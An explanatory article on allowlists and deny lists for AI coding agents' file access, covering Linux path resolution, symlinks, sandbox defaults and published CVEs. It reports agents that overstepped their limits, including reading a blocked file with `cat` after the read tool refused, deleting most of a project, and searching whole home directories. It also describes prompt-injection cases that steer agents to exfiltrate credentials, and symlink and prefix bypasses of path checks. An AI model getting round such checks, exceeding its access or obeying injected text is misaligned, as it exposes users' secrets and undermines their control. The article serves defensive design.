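# Allowlists and deny lists for AI agent file access

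## Agents, file paths, links and the two kinds of list

An AI coding agent is a program that connects a large language model to a computer so that the model can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. An agent needs file access to be useful, but on an ordinary machine it has far more than the job requires. A file-access policy can narrow that access with an allowlist, which names what the agent may open, or a deny list, which names what it may not. Many policies use both. Both kinds of list identify files by name, and much of the trouble with them arises because a file can have several names and a name can come to refer to a different file.

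### Why the agent can read what its user can

A developer, Dana, starts an agent in the directory `/home/dana/shop` on a rented Linux machine in the cloud. The directory holds the code of an online shop and is the agent's workspace, the project directory in which Dana wants it to work, but by default Linux does not confine the agent to it. Every running program is a process with a numeric user ID. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses that ID and the file's owner to decide which of the file's permission bits apply, as the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes. The agent's process has Dana's user ID because Dana started it. According to another manual page, *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, so the test runner that the agent starts, and any script that the test runner starts, also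 run under Dana's user ID.

Dana's private SSH key, a file used to log in to servers, has permission bits that let only its owner read it. These stop other accounts on the machine from reading the key, but they don't stop the agent, because it runs under Dana's account.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents misuse file access, reports that a single session may involve hundreds of file operations and shell commands, all with the user's privileges. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026) warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured. Once a user approves a prompt, or the agent runs a shell command, the agent can reach authentication keys and protected university data.

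### File tools and shell commands

The model can access the disk only by sending a request, called a tool call, to the agent program, which carries it out. A tool call can reach a file by two routes.

A file tool is a read, edit or search function built into the agent program. The path is a separate part of the request, so the program can check it against its rules before opening anything. Claude Code's Read and Edit tools work this way. They run inside the agent's own process and, according to Anthropic, "do not spawn arbitrary code".

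With a shell command, the agent program passes a line of text to the shell, which starts other programs that open files on their own. Suppose Dana's agent runs `npm test`. The command names no file, but it starts a test runner, which loads scripts that may open anything Dana could open. The agent program gets back only the output, and a rule on the Read tool doesn't apply to the files those scripts open.

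Vendors have closed part of this gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also applies its Read and Edit deny rules to file commands it recognises in a shell line, such as `cat`, `head` and `tail`. The documentation lists gaps that remain, including a recursive search that never names the file and a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, an undated set of course slides, lists even plain `cat` among the things a Read rule cannot stop. Anthropic's documentation is the better guide on that detail, but the slides are right that the rules govern tool calls and not the processes those calls start.

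Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of file misuse, 77 of which involve a shell command that bypassed the rules on built-in tools. In several of these, the read tool blocked access to a file and the agent then read the same file with `cat`. An operating-system sandbox addresses this problem by enforcing limits on a running process, whatever command started it.

### One file, several names

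A path such as `/home/dana/shop/.env` describes how to reach a file. Linux tracks the file itself by its inode number, not by its name. The kernel follows the path one component at a time, starting from the root directory if the path begins with a slash and from the process's current directory if it does not. Several paths can lead to the same file.

The simplest case is `..`, which stands for the parent directory. The path `/home/dana/shop/../.ssh/id_ed25519` starts with Dana's workspace path but refers to the SSH key outside it.

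A symbolic link (or symlink) is a small file whose content is another path. The manual page *symlink(7)* describes it as a pointer to another name and not to an underlying object. On Dana's machine, `shop/docs/key` is a symlink containing the path `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. When a program in the workspace opens `docs/key`, the kernel looks up `docs`, finds that `key` is a link, and follows the path inside it from the root directory. The program therefore gets the private key by opening `docs/key`. Nearly every system call follows links in the directory part of a path, and most also follow a link in the final position, but deleting and renaming act on the link itself. A link can point to another link, and Linux stops following them after 40.

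The permission bits of an ordinary symbolic link don't matter here. Creating a link gives nobody new access, since Dana's processes could already read the key. It only adds another name for the key, and a file-access rule works on names. The UT Austin slides show the same situation with a link inside a project directory, `/repo`, that leads to payroll data outside it.

Hard links are harder to spot because they contain no path to follow back. A hard link is another directory entry for the same inode, and neither entry is the original. It cannot refer to a directory or to a file in another file system. A mount attaches a whole file system at a directory, so that the directory's path leads into the new file system. A bind mount is a variant that attaches an existing directory at a second location, which gives everything below it a second path.

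The resolved path is the path that remains after every symbolic link and `..` has been followed. For `shop/docs/key`, it is `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The resolved path is therefore much better to compare with a list than the path in the request. An object can still have more than one resolved path, because hard links and bind mounts don't contain a path to follow.

### Allowlists, deny lists and the default

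The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an allowlist as a "documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision." It defines a blocklist, another word for a deny list, in the same way but with "blocked" in place of "allowed".

The important difference between an allowlist and a deny list is how unlisted paths are treated. With an allowlist, the agent may open only the listed paths. With a deny list, the agent may not open the listed paths, and any other path is either permitted or left to other rules. The default is what happens to a path that no rule names.

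Suppose Dana writes a read allowlist whose only entry is the workspace. The agent cannot read the cloud credentials in the home directory, even if Dana has forgotten that they exist, but it can read every password inside the workspace. If Dana instead writes a deny list for `.env` files and the `.ssh` directory, the agent cannot read those, but it can still read a key in a notes file. The notes file is an enumeration gap, which is something a list should have named but does not, because its author forgot it, did not know of it or could not foresee it.

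Products use these words more loosely. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool run without manual approval, so if no allow rule covers a path, Claude Code may ask the user instead of refusing access. Ask rules always prompt the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. Dana can therefore allow the whole workspace and deny `.env` within it, but if Dana denies the whole home directory, an allow rule can't restore access to the shop.

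A list also applies to particular operations, such as reading or writing. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Permissions*, describes a built-in profile named `:workspace` that allows writes inside the workspace and in the system's temporary directories. This limit on writing doesn't specify what the agent may read, although a reader could easily take the name to mean that the agent sees only the workspace.

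Most people who write these lists use glob patterns, which are path patterns with wildcards, rather than naming every file. Under the traditional rules, described in the manual page *glob(7)*, `*` matches any run of characters that doesn't include a slash. The pattern `/home/dana/*/.env` therefore matches `/home/dana/shop/.env` but not `/home/dana/shop/api/.env`. The version-control program Git adds a double asterisk for its ignore files. A leading `**/` matches in all directories, so `**/.env` matches a `.env` file at any depth.

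Under traditional shell rules, a pattern must match a leading dot explicitly, so `*.env` skips a file named just `.env`. Claude Code follows Git's syntax, in which `*.env` covers every file whose name ends in `.env`, including that one. A pattern tested in the shell may therefore match different files when used in a policy.

### Honest mistakes and outsiders

A policy has to hold in two situations: the agent makes an honest mistake, or an outsider steers it.

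Most of the publicly reported problems are mistakes. Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports cover 13 agent programs and date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. In one case, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory. A search like that on Dana's machine would pass through the cloud credentials, the notes and an old backup, even with no attacker involved. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, so a line in the prompt telling the agent to leave the keys alone is no substitute for a rule the program enforces. Secret leaks make up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated exploits, and 42% involve harm outside the project directory.

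An outsider can misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which is text, for example in a project file, bug report or web page, that the agent reads and takes as an instruction. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text in Microsoft's development platform that can lead an agent to access sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. According to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on 5 December 2026 that it had found 531 web domains serving the same file. The file was written as a backup routine for coding agents and contained instructions to copy a project's whole committed history, including any password ever committed, to an unfamiliar server. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent complied.

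Prompt injection accounts for only 21 of the 290 reports, but that count is weak evidence of how the two risks compare, because people report what they notice. A wiped directory is hard to miss. Security researchers reported the cases in which the victim never found out, and these typically involved credentials being silently sent off the machine.

An outsider can also prepare the repository, the project folder that a developer downloads and opens. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a repository that looked clean put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that the company Manifold Security found in seven command-line agents. None of them required fooling the model. In each, the repository's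 own Git configuration named a command, and the agent program ran it as the user, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In two of the products, this happened before the user had said whether to trust the folder. A list that governs only file tools does not restrict code that starts this way.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose requests must be checked by a separate component. All four agents they examined enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. These were general-purpose assistants, so the finding may not hold for coding agents. The approach still applies to coding agents, because a request for `~/.aws/credentials` looks the same whether a confused model or an attacker's text produced it.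 However, a mistaken agent mostly uses file names it comes across, while an attacker can choose the name and include a matching link in the repository.

### Dana's seven targets

Dana wants seven things to stay unread. Preventing reads matters because nobody can undo them. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but once a secret enters the context of a model that runs on someone else's servers, it has left Dana's control. A secret in the model's context can also turn up later in a log, a commit or a web request.

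Six of the targets are files, directories, or text inside a file. The seventh is the metadata service, which is reachable from inside a cloud machine and returns information about that machine. Anthropic gives its address as 169.254.169.254. In the paths below, `~` stands for `/home/dana`.

| Target | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| `~/shop/.env` | It holds the shop's database password and lies inside the workspace. |
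| `~/shop/docs/key` | It is a symbolic link to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the private key to Dana's servers. |
| `~/shop-backup` | This old copy of the shop, with customer data, lies outside the workspace but has a path that begins with the same characters. |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | It holds the keys to Dana's Amazon cloud account, in a standard and widely known place. |
| `~/notes/deploy.txt` | It contains a copy of a key under a name that suggests nothing secret. |
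| A token in `~/shop/tests/fixtures.json` | Someone pasted a working access token into test data that the agent has good reason to read. |
| The metadata service | It can hand out temporary cloud credentials, and it has no file path at all. |

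## Choosing the default for paths no rule names

Dana's seven targets are a tiny share of the files on the machine. A Linux installation with a few development tools holds hundreds of thousands of files, and every new package adds more, so no list will name them all. The default applies to every path the list leaves out. It can permit access, refuse it, or require the agent to stop and ask the user.

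### The argument for refusing

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic case for refusing access by default. One of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a program starts with no access, and each rule grants it some. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

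Their reasoning assumes that people who write policies make mistakes. In a large system, somebody will give some files too little thought, and the effect depends on the kind of list. Suppose Dana writes a read allowlist and forgets `~/.nvm`, the directory that holds Node.js. `npm test` fails the first time the agent runs it, and Dana adds the path. Now suppose Dana writes a deny list and forgets `~/notes/deploy.txt`. Nothing fails, so the agent can read the key in that file for months, and Dana has no reason to look until somebody else uses the key. Bugs in the checking code follow the same pattern. A faulty check that grants access tends to refuse too much, which users notice quickly, while one that denies access tends to let too much through.

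Saltzer and Schroeder argued from design experience and did not count failures. Their argument also covers only the entries an author leaves out. A missing allowlist entry is normally just a nuisance, but an entry that is too broad fails as quietly as a gap in a deny list. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, includes both faults. CWE-183 is a list of allowed inputs that is too permissive, and CWE-184 is a list of disallowed inputs that is incomplete, which corresponds to an enumeration gap in a deny list.

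A missing allowlist entry doesn't always cause a visible error. Many programs treat a configuration file they can't open as missing and use their built-in settings. If Dana's allowlist omits a code checker's settings file, the checker may run with its standard rules and report no problems, leaving Dana with a wrong result and no error message. This is still better than a leaked key, but a clean first run doesn't prove that an allowlist is complete.

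### What a refusal costs

The argument so far leaves out that people get around a policy when its refusals stop them working. Saltzer and Schroeder address this with another of their eight principles, psychological acceptability, which says that an interface should be easy enough for users to apply the protection routinely and correctly.

The best evidence on how agent users behave comes from Zhong and colleagues, who studied 290 reports. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. They developed their categories by hand on 100 reports, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. A report can fall under several causes.

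They count 41 reports in which a sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor. Others were running but still let the agent delete project files or leak credentials it could reach. When a command fails in the sandbox, several products offer to run it again outside, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

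Fixed policies that suited the task badly contributed to 130 reports, but this figure alone doesn't support either default. It combines policies that permitted the harm with policies so restrictive that people bypassed them, and the study doesn't count them separately. Public reports also can't show how often a refusal prevented harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

The same study also measured the inconvenience in a controlled test. The researchers gave agents 112 small tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and some led outside through a symbolic link. A test program approved every request in place of the user. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, completed 92% of the tasks inside the project but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its built-in policy refused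 outside paths. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI each completed 97% of the outside tasks. Gemini CLI also needed the most approvals, averaging 2.2 per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code and 0.4 for Codex.

All of these tasks were legitimate, so refusals could only lower the product's score. The test couldn't measure any harm that strict rules prevent. Still, a user who sees nearly half of such requests fail may well turn on YOLO mode.

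A default of asking the user only helps if the prompt gives them enough information to decide. In a second test, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Codex ran each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction, and asked whether to run it outside. The prompt showed the command but gave no sign of the damage it would do, so a reasonable user would approve it and override the sandbox's default refusal.

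YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system built by the same researchers, asks the user more useful questions. By default, it lets the agent work freely in the project but asks before an access to the home directory, naming the path, the operation and the program. The user can set a lasting rule for that path from the prompt. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. On the 112 tasks, Claude Code running on YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time with 0.4 approvals per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. The researchers were testing their own system on single operations, and a real build opens far more paths, so the reduction in approvals may be smaller in practice. The design suggests that asking works when the question concerns a file and the user's answer can be kept as a rule.

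### Evidence from application allowlisting

Organisations faced the same choice of default long before AI agents, when deciding which programs could run on their computers. Antivirus software traditionally works as a deny list. It blocks programs that match the signatures, or identifying patterns, of known malware and permits everything else. Application allowlisting instead blocks every program that an administrator has not approved.

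Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judge in NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (an older term for allowlisting) that allowlisting can stop unknown malware significantly better than conventional antivirus software. Attackers increasingly tailor malware to a target, so a signature for it may not exist yet. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for signals intelligence and cyber security, calls application control one of the most effective ways to protect a system. Both agencies base their guidance on experience, and neither reports a measured fall in infections.

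The comparison only partly applies to file access. Malware authors change their programs to evade signatures, but nobody moves `~/.aws/credentials` to evade Dana's deny list. A deny list therefore protects secrets in standard places better than it blocks new malware. The comparison holds well for `~/notes/deploy.txt`, because no vendor could have predicted that file.

The guidance is more useful for its detailed account of how allowlists go wrong. Approving programs by directory is the easiest method to maintain, but Sedgewick and colleagues call a path a very weak criterion by itself, since anything added to the directory later may run too. They accept it where strict controls limit who can add or change files there, and the Australian Signals Directorate sets the same condition. The Directorate's sample rules for Microsoft Windows approve everything under the Windows directory, then add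 a deny list of exceptions, five for ordinary programs and eleven for scripts, including the directories for temporary files and scheduled tasks.

Dana's entry for `~/shop` has the same weakness, since it admits whatever anyone later puts in the workspace.

Attackers can also misuse programs on the allowlist. Most allowlists approve many built-in Windows tools because the system needs them, and intruders use those tools instead of their own malware. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends also blocking the programs on Microsoft's block list and keeping antivirus software. An agent's allowlist has the same problem if it approves a tool that can open files or start other programs, as Git can.

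Maintaining an allowlist is also a burden. An administrator can identify an approved program precisely by its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. But every security update changes the hash, and the computer blocks the updated program until somebody amends the list. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest that an allowlisting product may be unsuitable if people have to disable it to install updates. They recommend allowlisting most strongly for high-risk machines, find it more practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and consider it generally infeasible on standalone computers without central management.

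A developer's machine is a poor candidate by that standard, but the agent's job is much narrower than that of Dana, who may run any program on a given day. The agent works on one shop with one set of tools, so its list can stay fairly short.

### How current agents treat an unlisted path

Defaults differ between agent products, and may also differ between file tools and shell commands within the same product. The table gives the defaults that Zhong and colleagues recorded for their 2026 study. "Fallback" means the agent offers to run a command outside the sandbox after the command fails inside it.

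| Agent | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads freely, asks before writing | Asks | Off until the user enables it |
| Codex CLI | Reads and writes freely | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Reads and writes freely | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Reads freely, asks before writing | Refuses | Off until the user enables it |
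| Cursor | Reads and writes freely | Reads and writes freely | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Reads freely, asks before writing | Refuses | Off until the user enables it |

Cursor's file tools come closest to a pure deny list. They permit any path, and users can add exclusions, which are enforced on a best-effort basis. The file tools in Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse outside paths, but the sandbox that would confine shell commands is off by default in both products. These products change often, so readers should check the installed version before relying on any row.

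Claude Code's sandbox sets very different defaults for reading and writing. Once Dana turns it on, an allowlist lets shell commands write only to the workspace, a temporary directory, and any directory Dana has added. Anthropic describes the default for reading as access to the entire computer except certain denied directories, and no built-in deny list covers credentials. A test script in Dana's sandbox can therefore read `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/notes/deploy.txt` and the old backup. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

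The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` changes this. When it is on, sandboxed commands can't access the home directory or other places that hold user files, apart from a set of exceptions, and the file tools can't read outside the workspace in any permission mode. The setting also matters to people who never use the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally runs commands such as `cat`, `head` and `grep` without a prompt, and this setting changes that for paths outside the workspace. Without it, Claude Code might show a prompt before its Read tool opens Dana's notes but not before `cat` does.

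To keep an outside directory reachable under this setting, the user adds it as a working directory, which also lets sandboxed commands write to it. If Dana wants the agent to consult an older project without changing it, Dana needs a separate rule against writing there.

A default also has to cover the case where the sandbox fails to start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit at startup instead, as the principle of fail-safe defaults would recommend. By default, the model can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Dana can turn this off with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`, but commands that Dana has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

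OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, denies both reads and writes by default. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026), its policy lists the paths the agent may read and those it may both read and write, and the Linux kernel refuses access to everything else. The standard policy leaves out `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, so Dana would not need to remember to block either. NVIDIA is promoting its own product here, and its claim covers only unlisted directories, so it does not address a password stored inside a listed one.

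OpenShell also fixes the file policy when it creates the sandbox. An agent can't get the policy widened during a job, but Dana has to start a new sandbox to add a forgotten path. A complete list therefore matters more in OpenShell than in a product that lets the user add paths while the agent works.

### Why reading is harder to allowlist than writing

Most of these products restrict writing more tightly than reading because a program usually writes to a few predictable places but reads from many more. Dana's test suite writes its results in the workspace, some scratch files in a temporary directory, and perhaps a cache. Before it can do that, the system loads shared libraries, Node.js reads its own modules, and other code looks for security certificates, time-zone data and configuration files in the home directory. Nobody chose these paths for the project, and most developers could not list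 them from memory.

The configuration discussed two headings below gives a rough idea of the difference. It needed 3 extra paths for writing and 13 for reading, and the 13 cover only the home directory, because the configuration leaves the system directories readable.

The user can often say in advance what an agent should change, but not everything it will need to read, because finding that out is part of the task. Before it can fix a bug, for example, the agent has to find the cause, which may be in a library, a log or a neighbouring project. Zhong and colleagues found legitimate reasons for going outside the project throughout their reports, including programs that read user configuration and people who work across several directories.

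Since Dana cannot undo a read, the operation that is harder to restrict is also the one where a mistake lasts longer.

A workable compromise is to set different defaults for different parts of the file system. System directories such as `/usr` hold mostly the same public files on every machine, so leaving them readable carries little risk. The home directory holds nearly everything personal, so the policy blocks it and reopens only what the work requires. `/etc`, mounted drives and directories for server data need closer review because administrators sometimes keep passwords there. Claude Code's setting for outside reads roughly follows this plan. It protects less than a full allowlist, but one person can maintain the list.

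### Drafting a read allowlist

Dana can base the list on a record of a normal build. On Linux, the diagnostic tool `strace` can log every path that a program and its child processes try to open:

`strace -f -e trace=%file -o opened.txt npm test`

The recording should start from a known state. Sedgewick and colleagues advise building an application allowlist from a machine that no end user has used, because a list made on an infected machine may approve the infection. For Dana this means a fresh copy of the project, dependencies that Dana trusts, and no agent running. Otherwise the list may grant permanent access to whatever a malicious package read.

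One test run is not enough. Dana should also record the build, the code checker, a commit and any other job the agent will do. The log will contain many failed attempts, since programs look for the same file in several places, and Dana can drop most of these. The successful ones fall into a small number of directories. Suppose they look like this:

| Path in the record | What opened it | Dana's decision |
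|---|---|---|
| `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc/ssl` | Node.js and the system libraries | Leave readable |
| `~/shop` | The tests | Allow |
| `~/.nvm` | Node.js, which is installed there | Allow for reading only |
| `~/.npmrc` | The package manager, npm | Leave out, as it may hold an access token |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | A cloud library looking for a login | Leave out |

The last two rows show why Dana shouldn't turn the record straight into a policy. A log records what a program opened, which can be more than it needed. Cloud libraries commonly look for credentials automatically, even in a test that never contacts the cloud. Dana should run the job with access to each doubtful entry blocked, and keep the entry only if the job fails.

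Narrowing also means replacing a directory with a single file where one file is enough. But an entry can be too narrow. If Dana allows only the directory of the current Node.js version, the next upgrade will break the tests, much as a security update breaks an allowlist of hashes. Allowing all of `~/.nvm` adds little risk, because it holds programs and, as far as Dana knows, no credentials. For a directory that mixes settings and logins, narrower entries are worth the extra maintenance.

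Dana then turns the list on and runs every job again. NIST recommends the same sequence for application allowlists: run the list in a monitoring mode that logs problems without blocking anything, add what is missing, test again, and only then introduce enforcement gradually. When the list blocks a job, Dana makes the smallest addition that fixes the problem. If a job needs a secret, as publishing a package might, Dana can run it by hand and keep the secret off the list.

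The list will go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to validate their application rules at least once a year. A project that changes its tools every few months needs a new recording each time. Dana should remove old entries at the same time, because unused entries cause no errors that would reveal them.

### A published configuration, entry by entry

The German software company makandra has published a configuration of this kind for Claude Code. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* denies sandboxed commands read access to the whole home directory and then reopens 13 paths. Anyone who copies it allows reads of the same 13 paths, so it is worth checking them for credentials.

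| Reopened path | What to check |
|---|---|
| `.` | This should be the project, with any secrets in it. |
| `~/projects/another-project` | This stands for a second project, which may have its own `.env` file. |
| `~/.claude` | It contains Claude Code's credential store. |
| `~/.config/glab-cli/` | The GitLab command-line client keeps its configuration here, possibly with a login token. |
| `~/.gitconfig` | It normally holds a name and preferences, but some users put a token in a server address. |
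| `~/.config/mise`, `~/.config/Claude/config.json`, `~/.agents` | These hold settings, so their contents depend on the user. |
| `~/.ssh/known_hosts` | It lists servers and their public keys, without any private key. |
| `~/.rbenv`, `~/.nvm`, `~/.cache/node/corepack`, `~/.cache/ms-playwright` | These hold programming languages, tools and test browsers. |

At least one entry, `~/.claude`, does expose a credential. Anthropic says that Claude Code's credential store in that directory is `.credentials.json`, and the built-in protection for that file stops sandboxed commands from writing to it but not from reading it. On a machine where the login is in that file, the configuration blocks reads of the home directory but then allows reads of the agent's own login. makandra includes the directory so that users can ask Claude Code about its settings, but allowing only the settings file would be enough.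 This is the over-broad entry that CWE-183 describes, and it will never cause a command to fail.

The GitLab entry is probably a second case, since GitHub's equivalent client keeps a token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, which Anthropic uses as an example of a file to protect. The entry may also be largely unnecessary, because the configuration runs `glab` and `git` commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. Only calls that Claude Code keeps inside the sandbox, such as those that redirect their output to a file, would use the entry.

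Running `git` outside the sandbox is a considerable exception because Git can start other programs. The configuration also gives sandboxed commands access to all Unix sockets, which are channels to other programs on the same machine, so that tests can reach a database. If Docker is installed, one of those sockets may connect to it, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host. The list of 13 paths protects less when a command can use an unrestricted program to open files that aren't on it.

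The first entry in the list, `.`, may fail in the opposite way. makandra puts the configuration in the user's own settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, and explains that `.` means the directory where the user starts Claude Code. According to Anthropic, `.` in that file means `~/.claude`, and it means the project only in the project's settings file. If Anthropic's description applies to the installed version, sandboxed commands can't read a project in the home directory. Dana would find out with the first `npm test` and could fix the entry within minutes by writing out the full path, whereas the mistake in the `~/.claude` entry could last for years.

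For Dana's machine, a corrected version would allow `/home/dana/shop` and `~/.nvm`, leave out `~/.claude`, and keep Git in the sandbox where possible. It would still cover only shell commands, so Dana would need the setting for outside reads, or separate permission rules, to apply the same limits to the file tools. With shell commands and file tools both limited this way, the agent can't open `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/notes/deploy.txt` or `~/shop-backup` by those paths, although no rule names any of them. It can still read `.env` and the token in `fixtures.json`, which are inside the allowed workspace, and a file list can't cover the metadata service, which has no file path. Access to `docs/key` depends on whether the check uses the link's own path, which is in the workspace, or the path of the private key it points to.

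## Resolving symbolic links before deciding

To protect the SSH key behind `docs/key`, an agent program must resolve the path before it checks its lists. Several widely used programs have done this incorrectly, and published accounts of their mistakes show which details matter.

### A prefix that matched too much

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server reads, writes and lists files for applications such as Claude Desktop. The user gives the server an allowlist of directories when starting it, and the server should refuse every path outside them.

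Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways around that allowlist and reported them on 30 March 2025. Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. Each flaw has a number in the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Beber's *EscapeRoute* includes the code for `validatePath`, the function that decided whether to accept a path.

The function first turned the request into an absolute path and removed any `..`, then tested whether the result, compared as text, started with the path of an allowed directory. If Dana allows `/home/dana/shop`, the path `/home/dana/shop/cart.js` passes, as it should. `/home/dana/shop-backup/customers.csv` also passes, because its first 15 characters are the same.

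This flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes as a "colliding path prefix", let the model list, read and change files in any directory whose path began with an allowed directory's path. It can do harm without an attacker, since people often name a copy by adding to the original name, as Dana did with `shop-backup`. The fix is to compare whole path components. A path is inside `/home/dana/shop` if it is exactly that path or starts with `/home/dana/shop/`.

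Removing `..` from the text of a path is risky too. Suppose `~/shop/assets` is a link to `/srv/media/images`, and a request names `~/shop/assets/../list.txt`. Removing `assets/..` gives `~/shop/list.txt`, but the kernel follows the link before going up one level, so it opens `/srv/media/list.txt`. A program that checks the shortened path must therefore open that path too. The Filesystem server avoided this problem because `validatePath` returned the path for the server to use.

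### A refusal lost in an error handler

The server's developers had also thought of links. After the prefix test, `validatePath` called `realpath`, a standard function that follows every link and returns the resolved path, and then applied the same prefix test to the result. For Dana's link, the steps would have been these:

1. The requested path, `/home/dana/shop/docs/key`, passes the first test.
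2. `realpath` returns `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
3. That path is outside the allowed directory, so the function raises an "access denied" error.
4. The function's own error handler catches the error. Its purpose is to deal with new files, for which `realpath` also raises an error, so it checks the parent directory instead.
5. The parent, `/home/dana/shop/docs`, is inside the allowed directory. The function returns the requested path, and the server opens it and gets the key.

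The link check in step 3 correctly refused access, but the error handler treated the refusal like a missing file and continued. It should have continued only after a "no such file" error. A single test with a link to an outside file would have revealed the fault.

This flaw, CVE-2025-53109, let an attacker who could place a link read or write any file that the server's user could. Beber also showed that an attacker could run code by writing to a file that macOS acts on at login. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10. Version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws. For the older version numbers, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.3 as the fixed release and OSV's entry lists 0.6.4, so users should install 2025.7.1 or later.

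### Files that do not exist yet

The faulty handler existed because an agent has to create files, and a file that doesn't exist yet has no resolved path.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) gives a more careful rule. Commey built a broker for macOS, a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests before opening the file on its behalf. For a new file, the broker resolves the part of the path that already exists, following any links in it. It then appends the missing components exactly as written in the request, and refuses the request if any of them is `..`. The resulting path must lie inside the workspace. If Dana's agent asks to create `docs/2027/plan.md` and `docs/2027` doesn't exist, the broker resolves `docs` and appends `2027/plan.md`.

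A link to a missing file needs separate treatment. `realpath` fails on such a link with the same "no such file" error as for a new file, so even a corrected version of the handler would go on to check the parent directory. The parent is in the workspace, so the check passes, and the write follows the link and creates a file somewhere else. Cowan, Beattie and colleagues call such a link a "dangling symlink" in *RaceGuard*. One example is a link to `/etc/nologin`, a file whose existence blocks ordinary logins.

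To catch this case, the program can check whether the final name is itself a link before treating it as a new file. It can also open the file with `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` together, which creates the file only if nothing has that name and so fails on a dangling link too. Commey's broker instead writes a temporary file in the directory it has checked, then renames it to the requested name. Renaming replaces a link instead of following it.

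### Deny rules miss links too

A symbolic link can bypass an allowlist only if it sits inside an allowed directory. A deny list is easier to bypass, because the link can have any name the list doesn't cover.

Claude Code has had this problem twice. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), versions before 1.0.120 did not account for links when checking deny rules, so Claude Code could open a denied file through any link to it that it could reach. Four months later, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) recorded nearly the same fault in versions before 2.1.7. In its example, a user denies access to `/etc/passwd`, but Claude Code can still reach a link to it. Either the first fix was incomplete or a later change introduced the second fault. An agent searching the project could trigger either fault by accident if it came across such a link.

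A rule's path can also contain a link. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so a user who denied `/etc` would expect the rule to protect `/private/etc/hosts`, which is the same file as `/etc/hosts`. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path went through a linked directory did not apply to requests that used the real path. Developers on Linux who keep their settings in a shared folder and link to them from the home directory would have had the same gap. If Dana's `~/.aws` were a link to `/mnt/settings/aws`, a rule denying `~/.aws` would not have blocked a request for `/mnt/settings/aws/credentials`. Current versions resolve the directory in the rule as well as the path in the request.

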